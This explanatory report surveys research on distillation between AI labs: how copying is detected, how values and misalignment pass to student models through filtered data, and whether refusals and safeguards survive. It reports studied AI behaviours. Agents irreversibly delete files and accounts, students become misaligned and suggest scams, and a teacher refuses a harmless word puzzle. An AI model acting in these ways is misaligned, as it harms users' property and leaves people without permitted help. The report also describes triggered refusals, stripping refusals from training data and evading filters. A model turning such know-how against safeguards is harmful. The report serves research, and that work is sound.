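The p-values and detection rates above describe how a test behaves, but people often mistake them for the probability that a lab is guilty. That probability also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tested a similar trace on 100 marked and 100 unmarked student models, and it cautions that real cases may not divide so evenly.

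Take an illustrative example with invented numbers. Before looking at a model, an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that its developer distilled a certain rival. A telltale sign, such as giving the rival's name, appears in 40% of models distilled from that rival and 5% of other models. If the model shows the sign, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.05} \approx 77\%$$

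If instead the web is full of the rival's answers, so that 25% of other models also show the sign, finding it raises the probability to only 41%, because the sign is now much less informative. If the sign is missing, the probability falls from 30% to 21% in the first case and about 26% in the second, so its absence doesn't clear the developer either.

Measured error rates can go into the same formula. With an unfamiliar teacher, Rawat and colleagues' test detected 13 of 19 students and gave false positives in 5 of 19 cases. At those rates, a positive result would raise a 30% suspicion to about 53%. Chang and colleagues' watermark test, at its weaker setting, had a 45% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. If those rates held for the suspect, a positive result would raise the same 30% suspicion to more than 99%.

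Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. A model can learn ChatGPT's name, characteristic phrases and way of formatting lists from the same web pages, so an investigator who treated these as three independent signs would count those pages three times.

### What would settle a disputed case

The most direct evidence is the training data. A court or regulator could search it for answers that the teacher model's owner logged. Long exact matches, especially to answers that never appeared online, would be very hard to explain innocently. Account records of the kind Anthropic relies on can show that a lab collected answers, but not that it trained on them.

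If the training data stays secret but the suspect model's weights are public, the owner could run the watermark test on the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts and on similar answers it sent to unrelated customers. Web contamination should affect both sets about equally, so a much stronger signal from the first set would suggest that the suspect model was trained on answers collected through those accounts.

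For models without a watermark, an investigator would want saved versions from successive stages of training. If the resemblance already appears in the base model, web text is a plausible source. If it appears only after fine-tuning, it probably came from data the developer selected, though that could still be a public dataset. The investigator would also need comparison models trained on web text from the same period, and should decide how strong a resemblance counts as a match before testing the suspected model. Someone other than the accuser or the accused should run the test.

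An accused lab could clear itself by giving an independent examiner its fine-tuning data, the saved versions of its model, and enough records to show that nothing was missing. The referees of DeepSeek's *Nature* paper had only the company's denial and other labs' replications to rely on.

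## Whether values and preferences pass through unrelated data

Preferences and values are harder to see than style or a claimed identity. A student model can pick them up from a teacher model's data even when the data has no visible connection with them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their clearest results came from students that shared a base model with the teacher. Rival labs usually have different base models, so the question here is how much still passes between them.

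### The number-sequence experiment

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a copy of a language model to love owls and had this teacher write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that broke a strict numerical format, so no words remained. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction. The same happened with other animals and with trees.

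In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used 90 short examples to teach copies of the model to favour owls. Each of these "teachers" then continued 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. When asked about animals, the original model mentioned an owl in none of 300 answers, while the teachers mentioned one every time. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences mentioned one in 55.6% of answers. When each student became the teacher of the next, the rate was still 21.1% after ten generations. These rates are averages across three chains of models. The researchers chose two of the chains because their teachers produced an unusually high share of usable answers, so other teachers may pass on less of the preference.

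Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher. The student became misaligned even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In another version, the teacher wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems. They kept only traces that reached the right answer and looked harmless, but students trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

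The signal in the number lists seemed to be specific to a model. If the filters had simply missed ordinary hints about owls, any capable student should have picked them up, but numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano gave the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano and not to a Qwen model. Transfer also failed between most of the OpenAI models tested. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). The *Nature* version concludes that the effect occurs only when the two base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

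### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that fits this pattern. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher a little. One sufficiently small step of training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, also moves the student towards the teacher in general.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a one-step case of their own, and the core of it is short. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output for a given prompt changes when each weight changes slightly. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

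$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether the student's change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together, weight by weight, and add up the results:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. If the teacher's change was one small step towards a stronger preference for owls, the student's step also strengthens its preference for owls, or at least does not weaken it.

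An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls equals $a$, and a habit in the numbers it writes equals $a + b$. Training raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.3, so its number habit also rises to 0.3. The student starts as the same model and trains only on the number habit. Both weights affect that habit equally, so a step of size 0.5 raises each by 0.15. The student's number habit now matches the teacher's, and its liking for owls has risen to 0.15, half of the teacher's. If the liking for owls in another lab's model equaled $a - b$ instead, the same training would raise both weights by 0.15 and leave that liking at 0.

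The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, and it covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over a full training run, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance. In 78% of steps, the student's update overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, though the average overlap was tiny. When the researchers removed that overlap from each step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy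 on digits fell to chance.

Traits don't always transfer, even when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer weakened once training had moved the teacher very far from those weights. They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained a student to copy only its answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion. Convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, picked up almost none, because their answers about digits contained almost no information about how they handled clothing.

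Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is in language models. Most of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no effect in three models of seven or eight billion weights when all the weights were trained. It also reports no effect with plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a much smaller model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, after raising the step size considerably. The effect therefore does not require LoRA, though LoRA seems to make it much easier to obtain. A large lab that trains all of its model's weights might see less of the effect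 than the published rates suggest.

### Numbers from a different model family

Later experiments found that traits can pass through numbers to a student whose base model differs from the teacher's, though usually much more weakly. In the cleanest comparison, from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

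Tang and colleagues looked for the reason by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used small open models, mainly from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers have published many versions that differ in known ways. Some versions started pretraining from the same random weights, and others learned from the same text or saw it in the same order. The researchers tried many training settings and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

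| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
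| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so none of the factors the researchers varied was strictly necessary. Using the same model as teacher and student made by far the largest difference. Sharing initial weights helped in Pythia but not noticeably in OLMo, where sharing the pretraining text seemed to help more. The theorem doesn't cover these pairs, because pretraining had already moved the two models far apart. The gains in the last column are larger than a typical student's, because that column excludes every run that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the largest cross-model gains often appeared only after enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

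Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse. Swapping the roles of two models could greatly change how much passed between them. So if a lab's data had no effect on a rival's model, the lab still can't conclude that the rival's data is harmless to its own.

Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which preferences passed between families through filtered natural-language text, and another study in which they passed to a different model more readily through text than through numbers. This makes sense because models from different labs learn much the same word associations from the web, while the patterns in how they generate random numbers are less likely to match. But it also means that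 part of what passes through text may be meaning that a careful enough filter could find.

### More data and a borrowed identity

If the signal is a slight bias in what the teacher writes, a student will need many examples to pick it up from the noise. Dong and colleagues found this pattern when they trained students on increasing amounts of off-topic data. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite animal stood out from the alternatives in only 2 of 16 cases, and a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that favoured lions. With 40,000 examples, the right animal stood out in 14 cases. Repeating a small set of examples many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

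The researchers found a similar result when they instructed a teacher to be evil and trained its students only on numbers. A panel of AI judges rated 10.7% of the students' answers to open questions as unsafe after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. Human judges gave slightly higher figures. When asked how to make money quickly, the control student suggested selling unused belongings, while students trained on the larger sets suggested online scams.

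Dong and colleagues then tested whether a claimed identity could pass between model families. They told a Qwen teacher in its system prompt that it was GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral or Qwen. They removed all of these names from its output and used it to train a student based on Google's Gemma. With enough data, the student ranked the teacher's assigned identity above the others in all five cases. This took 20,000 examples for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for GPT and Claude.

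The Gemma student ranked GPT first without having seen any answers from an OpenAI model, because the instructions to a Qwen teacher had supplied the name. This complicates the use of a model's claimed identity as evidence of which models it was trained on. However, the test measured which name on a short list the student rated most likely, so it doesn't show how often the student would give that name unprompted in conversation. Scores also didn't always rise with more data, as Claude's was higher at 20,000 examples than at 150,000.

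### Opposed teachers and ordinary questions

Labs usually collect a rival's answers to useful questions, not random numbers, and *Imprinting* is the closest of these studies to that situation. The researchers gave two copies of Qwen3-32B opposite tendencies by training them on 22 short scenarios. They then tested each copy on scenarios where it had to choose between reaching a business goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. One copy avoided the harm in 24.9% of the test scenarios, the other in 56.3%, and the original model in 50.6%. All three did about equally well on knowledge tests.

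Next, the researchers asked the teachers 16,364 questions on science, technology and mathematics. They kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer from each version. The resulting training sets covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B as students on each set.

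All three students shifted towards their teacher's tendency. The Qwen student avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher, a gap of 27.7 points. For Granite the gap was 23.5 points. The teachers were 31 points apart, so these two students reproduced most of the difference. The cautious teacher's students also became more reluctant to act when only property was at stake, so their judgement had not simply improved. The effect was specific to this kind of decision, since compliance with openly harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher.

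The Qwen student's gap is weaker evidence about transfer between rival labs than Granite's, because that student comes from the same developer as its teacher. The Granite result shows a large transfer between model families. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers based on Mistral-Small, transfer was much weaker. Granite showed little difference between the two teachers, while Mistral's own Ministral still followed them to a smaller extent. The Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, almost as far as the Qwen ones, so a smaller difference between the teachers is unlikely to be the main reason. The researchers did not identify the cause, so nobody can yet predict from the names of two models how much will pass between them.

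### Political and religious opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested something closer to what people usually mean by values. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans differ, with groups divided by party, education or religion. They trained pairs of Llama teachers, one to answer like each group. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, one each of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on those answers, then gave the students the survey questions.

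Liu and colleagues took each student's answers that matched either group's majority and scored the student by the share that matched the first group's. They then subtracted the score of the student whose teacher favoured the second group from that of the student whose teacher favoured the first. The difference was positive for every type of student, test, group and teacher training they compared. It was also positive on survey questions the teachers had never trained on. Transfer was strongest for religion and weakest for the Qwen student.

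The students may simply have learned to pick a certain option, such as answer 1, which happened to match one group's opinions. That could explain some of the result on the common-sense test, which uses the same numbered options as the opinion training. It doesn't easily explain why opinions also passed through worked answers to mathematics problems, which have no options to choose from. However, the comparison shows only that the two students ended up with different opinions, not how far either had moved from its original opinions.

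### Agents that delete things

A value matters more when a model can act on it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then recorded 400 of its plans for harmless tasks such as writing reports. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On tasks where deleting something was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

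Some of that increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also chose destruction first 16.4% of the time. These teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and their students did the same. Dang and colleagues ran another test in which the agent could look around before acting and its commands took effect. The deletion-trained teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes. The rate was 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, such as archiving a file. This is good evidence that the habit itself had passed on. The deletion-trained teacher's student mostly obeyed instructions that explicitly forbade deletion.

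The evidence for transfer to another model family is much weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of cases on average, up from 16.2% before training. But the three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one ended below the starting rate. The average increase of 9.3 points was also smaller than the increase random harmless tasks caused in the Llama student, and Dang and colleagues report no such control for Qwen. In a separate test, training raised the rate at which the Qwen student first chose a particular command for changing file permissions from zero to 45%. This effect is larger, but it comes from a single pass over 20 tasks, and choosing that command isn't harmful in itself.

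### What filtering and later training can remove

Keyword filters didn't stop the transfer in any of these experiments. Dang and colleagues added an AI auditor, told to flag any plan that even hinted at deletion. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the students' average rate of destruction did not fall. The keyword filter may have contributed to the effect. It had discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion-trained teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers'. This left the two groups of students with different mixes of tasks, and a student might have learned something from the mix that no single plan contained. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the plans and the students still picked up the habit.

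Tang and colleagues found another signal that checking examples one at a time would miss, which is how often a teacher chooses each number. They generated new lists by drawing numbers at random in the same proportions as the teacher's. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so most of the signal in OLMo must have been in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

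Some of the signal in written answers is at divergence tokens, the positions where two teachers would predict different next words after the same preceding text. *Imprinting* ran both Qwen teachers over every answer and found that about 2% of positions were divergence tokens, mostly ordinary words. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other's, so deleting particular words from the data would not work. The researchers instead left the divergence tokens out of the training loss and compared the result with leaving out the same number of random positions.

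| Student | Positions left out | Harm avoided, cautious teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

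Leaving out the divergence tokens, which made up only 2% of the text, removed more than half of the gap for Granite and less than a third for Qwen, with no significant loss of accuracy on the questions. A lab that distils a rival's closed model would struggle to use this method, because it requires the teacher's predictions at every position and a second version of the same teacher, with a different tendency, for comparison.

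A lab can more easily have another model reword the answers. The researchers tried this with all three student models as rewriters, and in every combination the student of the cautious teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. But the choice of rewriter also mattered. Training on the original Qwen3 model's answers lowered the Qwen student's rate of avoiding harm by 14.5 points when Ministral had reworded them, and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had. Nobody had given either rewriter a special tendency, so rewording can replace some of one model's influence with another's.

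Later safety training helped more, but its effect depended heavily on the method. The researchers took students of the original teacher and of the harm-accepting teacher and trained them to favour the safer of two answers. In Granite, this raised the rate of avoiding harm by 28 points for one student and 37 for the other, and narrowed the gap between them from 16.6 points to 7.0. In Qwen, it raised the rates by only 7 to 8 points and left most of the gap in place. Training the students to copy safe answers backfired, and all four then avoided harm less than 8% of the time. A lab's own later training can therefore affect a student more than the choice of teacher does, for better or worse, without removing the teacher's influence.

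The researchers also found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's answers made the student more cautious without a significant loss of accuracy. This is simpler than searching for hidden signals, provided the lab knows which teacher has the problem.

Tests of the finished student can also miss a trait. Vo and colleagues' students were trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the conversation. When the researchers removed that prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. A lab that tested them only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. Dong and colleagues' results on the amount of data suggest that tests on a small pilot version can mislead in the same way.

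### From these experiments to commercial models

Together, the studies indicate that a lab training its model on many of a rival's answers will probably shift that model somewhat towards the rival's tendencies, even if the lab removes everything that openly expresses them. The studies are much weaker evidence of how large the shift would be.

Researchers had deliberately given most of the teachers an exaggerated trait. A commercial model's natural preferences may be weaker or more mixed, and competing models may already share many of them, which would leave less to pass on. The students were also small. Most had eight billion weights or fewer, and some had only 160 million. They usually learned from a single teacher and were tested without further training, whereas a commercial lab mixes data from many sources and adds extensive training of its own. However, such a lab may collect far more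 of the rival's text than any of these studies used, which could increase the transfer.

Some evidence comes from unmodified models. The opposite effects of Ministral and Granite as rewriters suggest that ordinary models leave traces strong enough to change a student's decisions, though differences in length or format might explain part of that. The Qwen model that became "depressive" after learning from Gemma is another case, but the emotion was partly visible in the data. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding agent that had learned from the recorded work of an unmodified Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent used the same full range of actions as Claude but chose among them more repetitively. Claude is a real commercial teacher, but the agent had copied working procedures that were plainly visible in its training data, so this doesn't show whether it also took on Claude's values.

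A decisive experiment would use unmodified commercial models as teachers and give them identical, ordinary tasks. Before any training, the researchers would pick several values on which the teachers measurably differ, such as how readily they accept a risk to bystanders. They would remove wrong answers and anything a careful reader could connect with those values. Then they would train copies of one large base model from an unrelated lab, each on a different teacher's answers, and one more copy on answers written by people. Every copy would go through the lab's normal later training. The researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure several times, because Dang and colleagues' results varied so much between runs.

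If each student ended up closer to its own teacher than to the other teachers on the chosen values, hidden transfer between commercial models would be real, and the size of the difference would show whether it is large enough to matter. Varying the share of the rival's answers in the data would show how much a lab can use before the effect appears. If the differences disappeared after the normal later training, labs could worry mainly about visible traits. The experiment would need permission from the teachers' owners, whose terms restrict training on outputs, and a lab would have to contribute a large base model and its usual training. None of the studies described here had such cooperation.

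## Whether refusals and safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another lab distils it without permission. Yet if a student model can pick up its teacher's values from answers about mathematics, a student of Claude might be expected to refuse dangerous requests much as Claude does. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "safeguards" covers both the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters, monitoring and account checks that it runs around the model. A student can copy refusals if its training data contains them, but it cannot copy the filters, monitoring or account checks.

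### What stays with the provider

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with and without these outer protections. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls them "system-level" safeguards and calls trained refusals "model-level" safeguards. To measure American models' full capabilities, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off but the trained refusals still in place.

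Anthropic's statement is true almost by definition for system-level safeguards. A filter is separate software that reads prompts and answers and blocks some of them. Distillation changes only the student's weights, so the filter stays on the provider's computers. The lab that trained the student can build its own filters, but if it releases the weights, other people can run the model without them.

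In DeepSeek's own tests, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time with the company's external risk-control system and over 20% of the time without it. For V3, the rates were about 5% and 15%. The downloadable versions of both models don't include the risk-control system.

A provider's filters can still affect a student model indirectly, because a blocked answer never reaches the training data. This withholds a skill from the student but doesn't teach it to refuse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched to models they judged to have weaker safeguards when Fable's safeguards hindered their work.

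### Refusals in copied answers

A model's trained refusals are ordinary text, so a student model can learn them like any other answer. This happened often in 2023, when developers of open chatbots took their training examples from ChatGPT. Some of those examples were refusals, and the students learned from them when to refuse and how to word a refusal. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, traced the refusals of models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM to ChatGPT's answers.

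Student models could also learn their teacher's mistakes. Hartford quotes an example from WizardLM's training data in which a fictional spy needs to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. In the recorded answer, the teacher model declines to help with espionage, although the request is only a word puzzle.

Hartford wanted people with different politics, religions and purposes to be able to choose their own restrictions. He deleted every refusal and biased answer he could find from WizardLM's training data, then repeated the original training on the rest. He reports that the new model was much more compliant, but gives no refusal rates for either model. The deleted answers are the most likely cause, since he kept the same base model and followed the original procedure as closely as he could. Refusals are easier to find than bias because many use the same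 stock phrases, and one reader asked how he could identify biased answers without introducing his own bias.

A model retrained without refusals still has some moral leanings. The Hugging Face model card for a similar retrained version of WizardLM warns that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs" and that no model built on it is truly uncensored. A base model learns from human writing, which includes plenty of moral judgement.

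A lab can also add refusals on purpose. For *RealSafe-R1* (2025), researchers had R1 write 15,000 reasoning traces with instructions to refuse harmful requests, then trained R1's openly distilled students on them. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of whether models refuse the right things, full refusals rose from 24.5% to 87.0% for the student with 14 billion weights and from 26.5% to 81.0% for the one with 32 billion. The original students had also learned from R1, so their low starting rates came from what DeepSeek put in the data, not from an inability to learn refusals from R1.

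On-policy distillation can also pass on refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model pushed so far towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students gained safety behaviour without this excessive caution. Like other on-policy methods, this method would be hard to use with a rival's closed model.

### When the data contains no refusals

Labs that want a rival's skill at coding or reasoning have little reason to collect its refusals. Even training only on harmless answers can weaken refusals the student model already had.

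In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took small chat models that had already learned to refuse and trained them on about 15,000 everyday instructions. Half of the training loss came from reference answers and half from matching the probabilities of a larger model in the same family. For comparison, they trained copies on the reference answers alone. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with on two standard tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

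| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Every student became more compliant, but in half of the rows, training on the reference answers alone increased compliance at least as much. Much of the increase therefore comes from further training of any kind. Llama's result on HarmBench is the clearest sign that the teacher has an added effect.

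These results are for training in the models' chat format, which wraps each message in special markers. Without the markers, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%. This is likely because a chat model learns to refuse in the chat format, so new training in that format interferes more with the habit. Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the student's format, but in their results, taking either the teacher or the student out of the chat format removed most of the damage in both Llama and Gemma.

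A teacher model whose own refusals are weak can erode its student's refusals further. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of a Llama-2 and a Qwen2.5 model to varying degrees by altering their internal activity. Each altered model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained an unaltered copy of the same model on the answers. They then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests.

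| Strength of the alteration | Llama-2 teacher complied | Llama-2 student complied | Qwen2.5 teacher complied | Qwen2.5 student complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

To measure how much of the weakness passed on, König and colleagues divide the increase in the student's compliance by the increase in the teacher's:

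$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's compliance rates. At the strongest setting, Qwen's ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, and Llama's is 0.32. The Llama student barely changed until its teacher had almost stopped refusing, while the Qwen student deteriorated steadily.

These results support only limited conclusions about rival labs, for two reasons. Each student was a copy of its teacher, and hidden traits pass most easily between copies. König and colleagues also did not test teachers altered in a random direction, so some of the loss may come from altering the teacher in any direction. The strongest alteration made 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs degenerate, though before training the students, the researchers discarded answers with repetition or other failures.

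### Refusals that depend on a trigger

König and colleagues tested whether a loss of refusals passes through harmless data, and *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) tests the same for a habit of refusing. The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma teacher models to refuse when a prompt contained a trigger, such as a made-up word, a number or a combination of common words, and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger was present.

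The researchers then trained students from the same families on 3,000 examples that did not teach the triggered refusal directly. The examples were either number sequences or answers to general questions. Some students copied the teacher's text, and others matched its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. Averaged over four triggers, the students that copied text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.19% for untrained models. The students that matched probabilities refused 20.47%.

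The largest effect came from a trigger made of words common in the training questions. With that trigger, a Gemma student trained to match its teacher's probabilities on general questions refused 85.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for one trained to copy the teacher's answers to the same questions. The copied text did pass on some of what other teachers had learned from two question-answering tests, so there was enough of it to teach the students something.

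Mansurov and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the teacher's behaviour each trait affects. A conditional refusal hardly changes the text a teacher writes when the trigger is absent, though the probabilities may still show a slight tendency to refuse when part of the trigger appears. König's alteration affected the teacher regardless of the prompt, which would help to explain why its effects passed through harmless text.

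An ordinary refusal is conditional too, because it depends on a harmful request. If the result carries over, a lab that trains a student model only on a closed model's answers to harmless questions should expect the student to learn few of the closed model's refusals. This extrapolates from small models, mostly trained only once, with artificial triggers. Student models in real use have already learned something about harm, and a request for a weapon is much less arbitrary than a made-up word, so more refusals might transfer than the result suggests.

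*Imprinting* is only weak evidence that refusals do not pass through ordinary answers. It found no consistent effect of the teacher on its students on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, but the two Qwen teachers hardly differed on those tests, so the study had little chance of finding one. The harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the cautious one with 5.0%. The training answers also contained no refusals.

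Later safety training strengthened or weakened refusals depending on the method, as it did with attitudes to risk. The Qwen and Granite students of the unmodified teacher at first complied with 21.0% and 9.0% of HarmBench requests. Training them to prefer the safer of two answers cut those rates to 7.0% and 0.5%, while training them to copy safe answers raised the rates to 60.0% and 64.5%.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

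The models openly distilled from R1 are the easiest real cases to examine because anyone can download them. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared reasoning models distilled from a stronger teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models.

| Measure | Instruction-trained models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity score, told to avoid toxic text | 13.5% | 13.8% |
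| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private details revealed after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Refusals to judge ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on events after training ended | 24.5% | 8.2% |

A single "safety" figure would hide the distilled models' mixed results. They refused far more of the moral questions and revealed fewer private details, but on a separate set of harmful requests, the safety score (the share of attempts that failed to get a harmful answer) fell from about 80% to 20%.

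The comparison does not establish that R1 caused these differences. DeepSeek started most of its students from base models or Qwen's mathematics models, not from the instruction-trained models used for comparison, so those students may never have had the refusals they appear to have lost. The teacher also does not determine the result by itself. The study puts s1.1, which also learned from R1's reasoning traces, in a separate supervised fine-tuning group, whose average toxicity score was 41.9%.

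Chinese-language tests showed a much smaller loss. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six R1 students with the models they started from. The students were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content, and further safety training raised them above the original models on every measure. Recognising risky content is a different skill from refusing to produce it, so refusals could still have fallen sharply.

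There is also some evidence that students inherit how R1 decides whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning trace largely determined whether R1's Llama and Qwen students would refuse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B settled on a refusal more gradually. Because the two students have different base models, their shared teacher is a natural explanation for the resemblance, though similar training procedures could also produce it.

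### Tests of the accused labs' models

Government tests of the accused labs' main models are more relevant to national security but less informative about distillation. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing a working exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

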